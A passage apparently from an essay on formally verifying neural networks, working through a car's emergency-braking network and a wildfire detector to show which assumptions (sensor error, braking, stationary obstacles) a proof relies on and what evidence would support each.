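At 1 metre per second the two sides are 1 and about 0.16, and at 40 they are 118 and 104. The left side is a straight line and the right side curves upwards, so the inequality also holds at every speed in between.

The verifier must then show that y > 0 whenever 0.025 ≤ v ≤ 1 and −0.02 ≤ d ≤ 1.2v. The lower limit on d is negative because a sensor with a 2-metre error can report an obstacle slightly behind the bumper. The smallest output in this region is 0.02, for an obstacle 3 metres away at 1 metre per second, so the property holds.

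| Part of the claim | What it states | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car brakes if the obstacle is at most three seconds away | the proof about the car |
| Region | 1 to 40 metres per second; reported distances from −2 metres to 3V | the car's speed limiter and the sensor's range |
| Conversion | The software divides metres by 100 and metres per second by 40 | tests of the car's own code |
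| Model | The network is one particular ONNX file, under one version of ONNX | a hash of the file, and a comparison with the running software |
| Arithmetic | Rounding changes the output by far less than 0.02 | a calculation that allows any order of operations |
| Tool | No counterexample exists | a certificate accepted by a separate checker |
| Sensors | Distance is within 2 metres, and speed is exact | measurements, in stated weather |
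| Vehicle | Full braking starts at once and slows the car by at least 8 metres per second every second; the car never accelerates | track tests and maintenance records |
| Surroundings | The obstacle is stationary, and the sensor first detects it beyond the stopping distance | a restriction on where people may use the car |

The table makes the weak assumptions easy to find. No speedometer is exact and no brake acts instantly, so an engineer should replace both assumptions with measured limits and redo the inequality, which has 14 metres to spare at top speed. The assumption in the last row is the most serious. A car travelling at 20 metres per second will hit a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, and the claim will still be true. Whoever is responsible for a particular street has to decide whether a car with that restriction is safe enough for it.

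No single tool produces all this evidence. Cordeiro and colleagues list five things a verification tool should offer: a rigorous semantics, support for the embedding gap, support for the implementation gap, proof certificates, and a link to training. They found no tool that offered all five, and some leading verifiers offered none. A team therefore has to combine several tools and confirm that they all represent the same network and property.

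The claim about the wildfire detector, which is already in operational use, needs the same rewriting. Besides the network that imitates the blur, it would have to name two pieces of software outside the proof that Refaeli and colleagues rely on. One aligns the earlier frame with the current one, and the other compensates when a weak fire is already visible in the earlier frame. If either fails, the detector may receive a pair of frames that no query covered.
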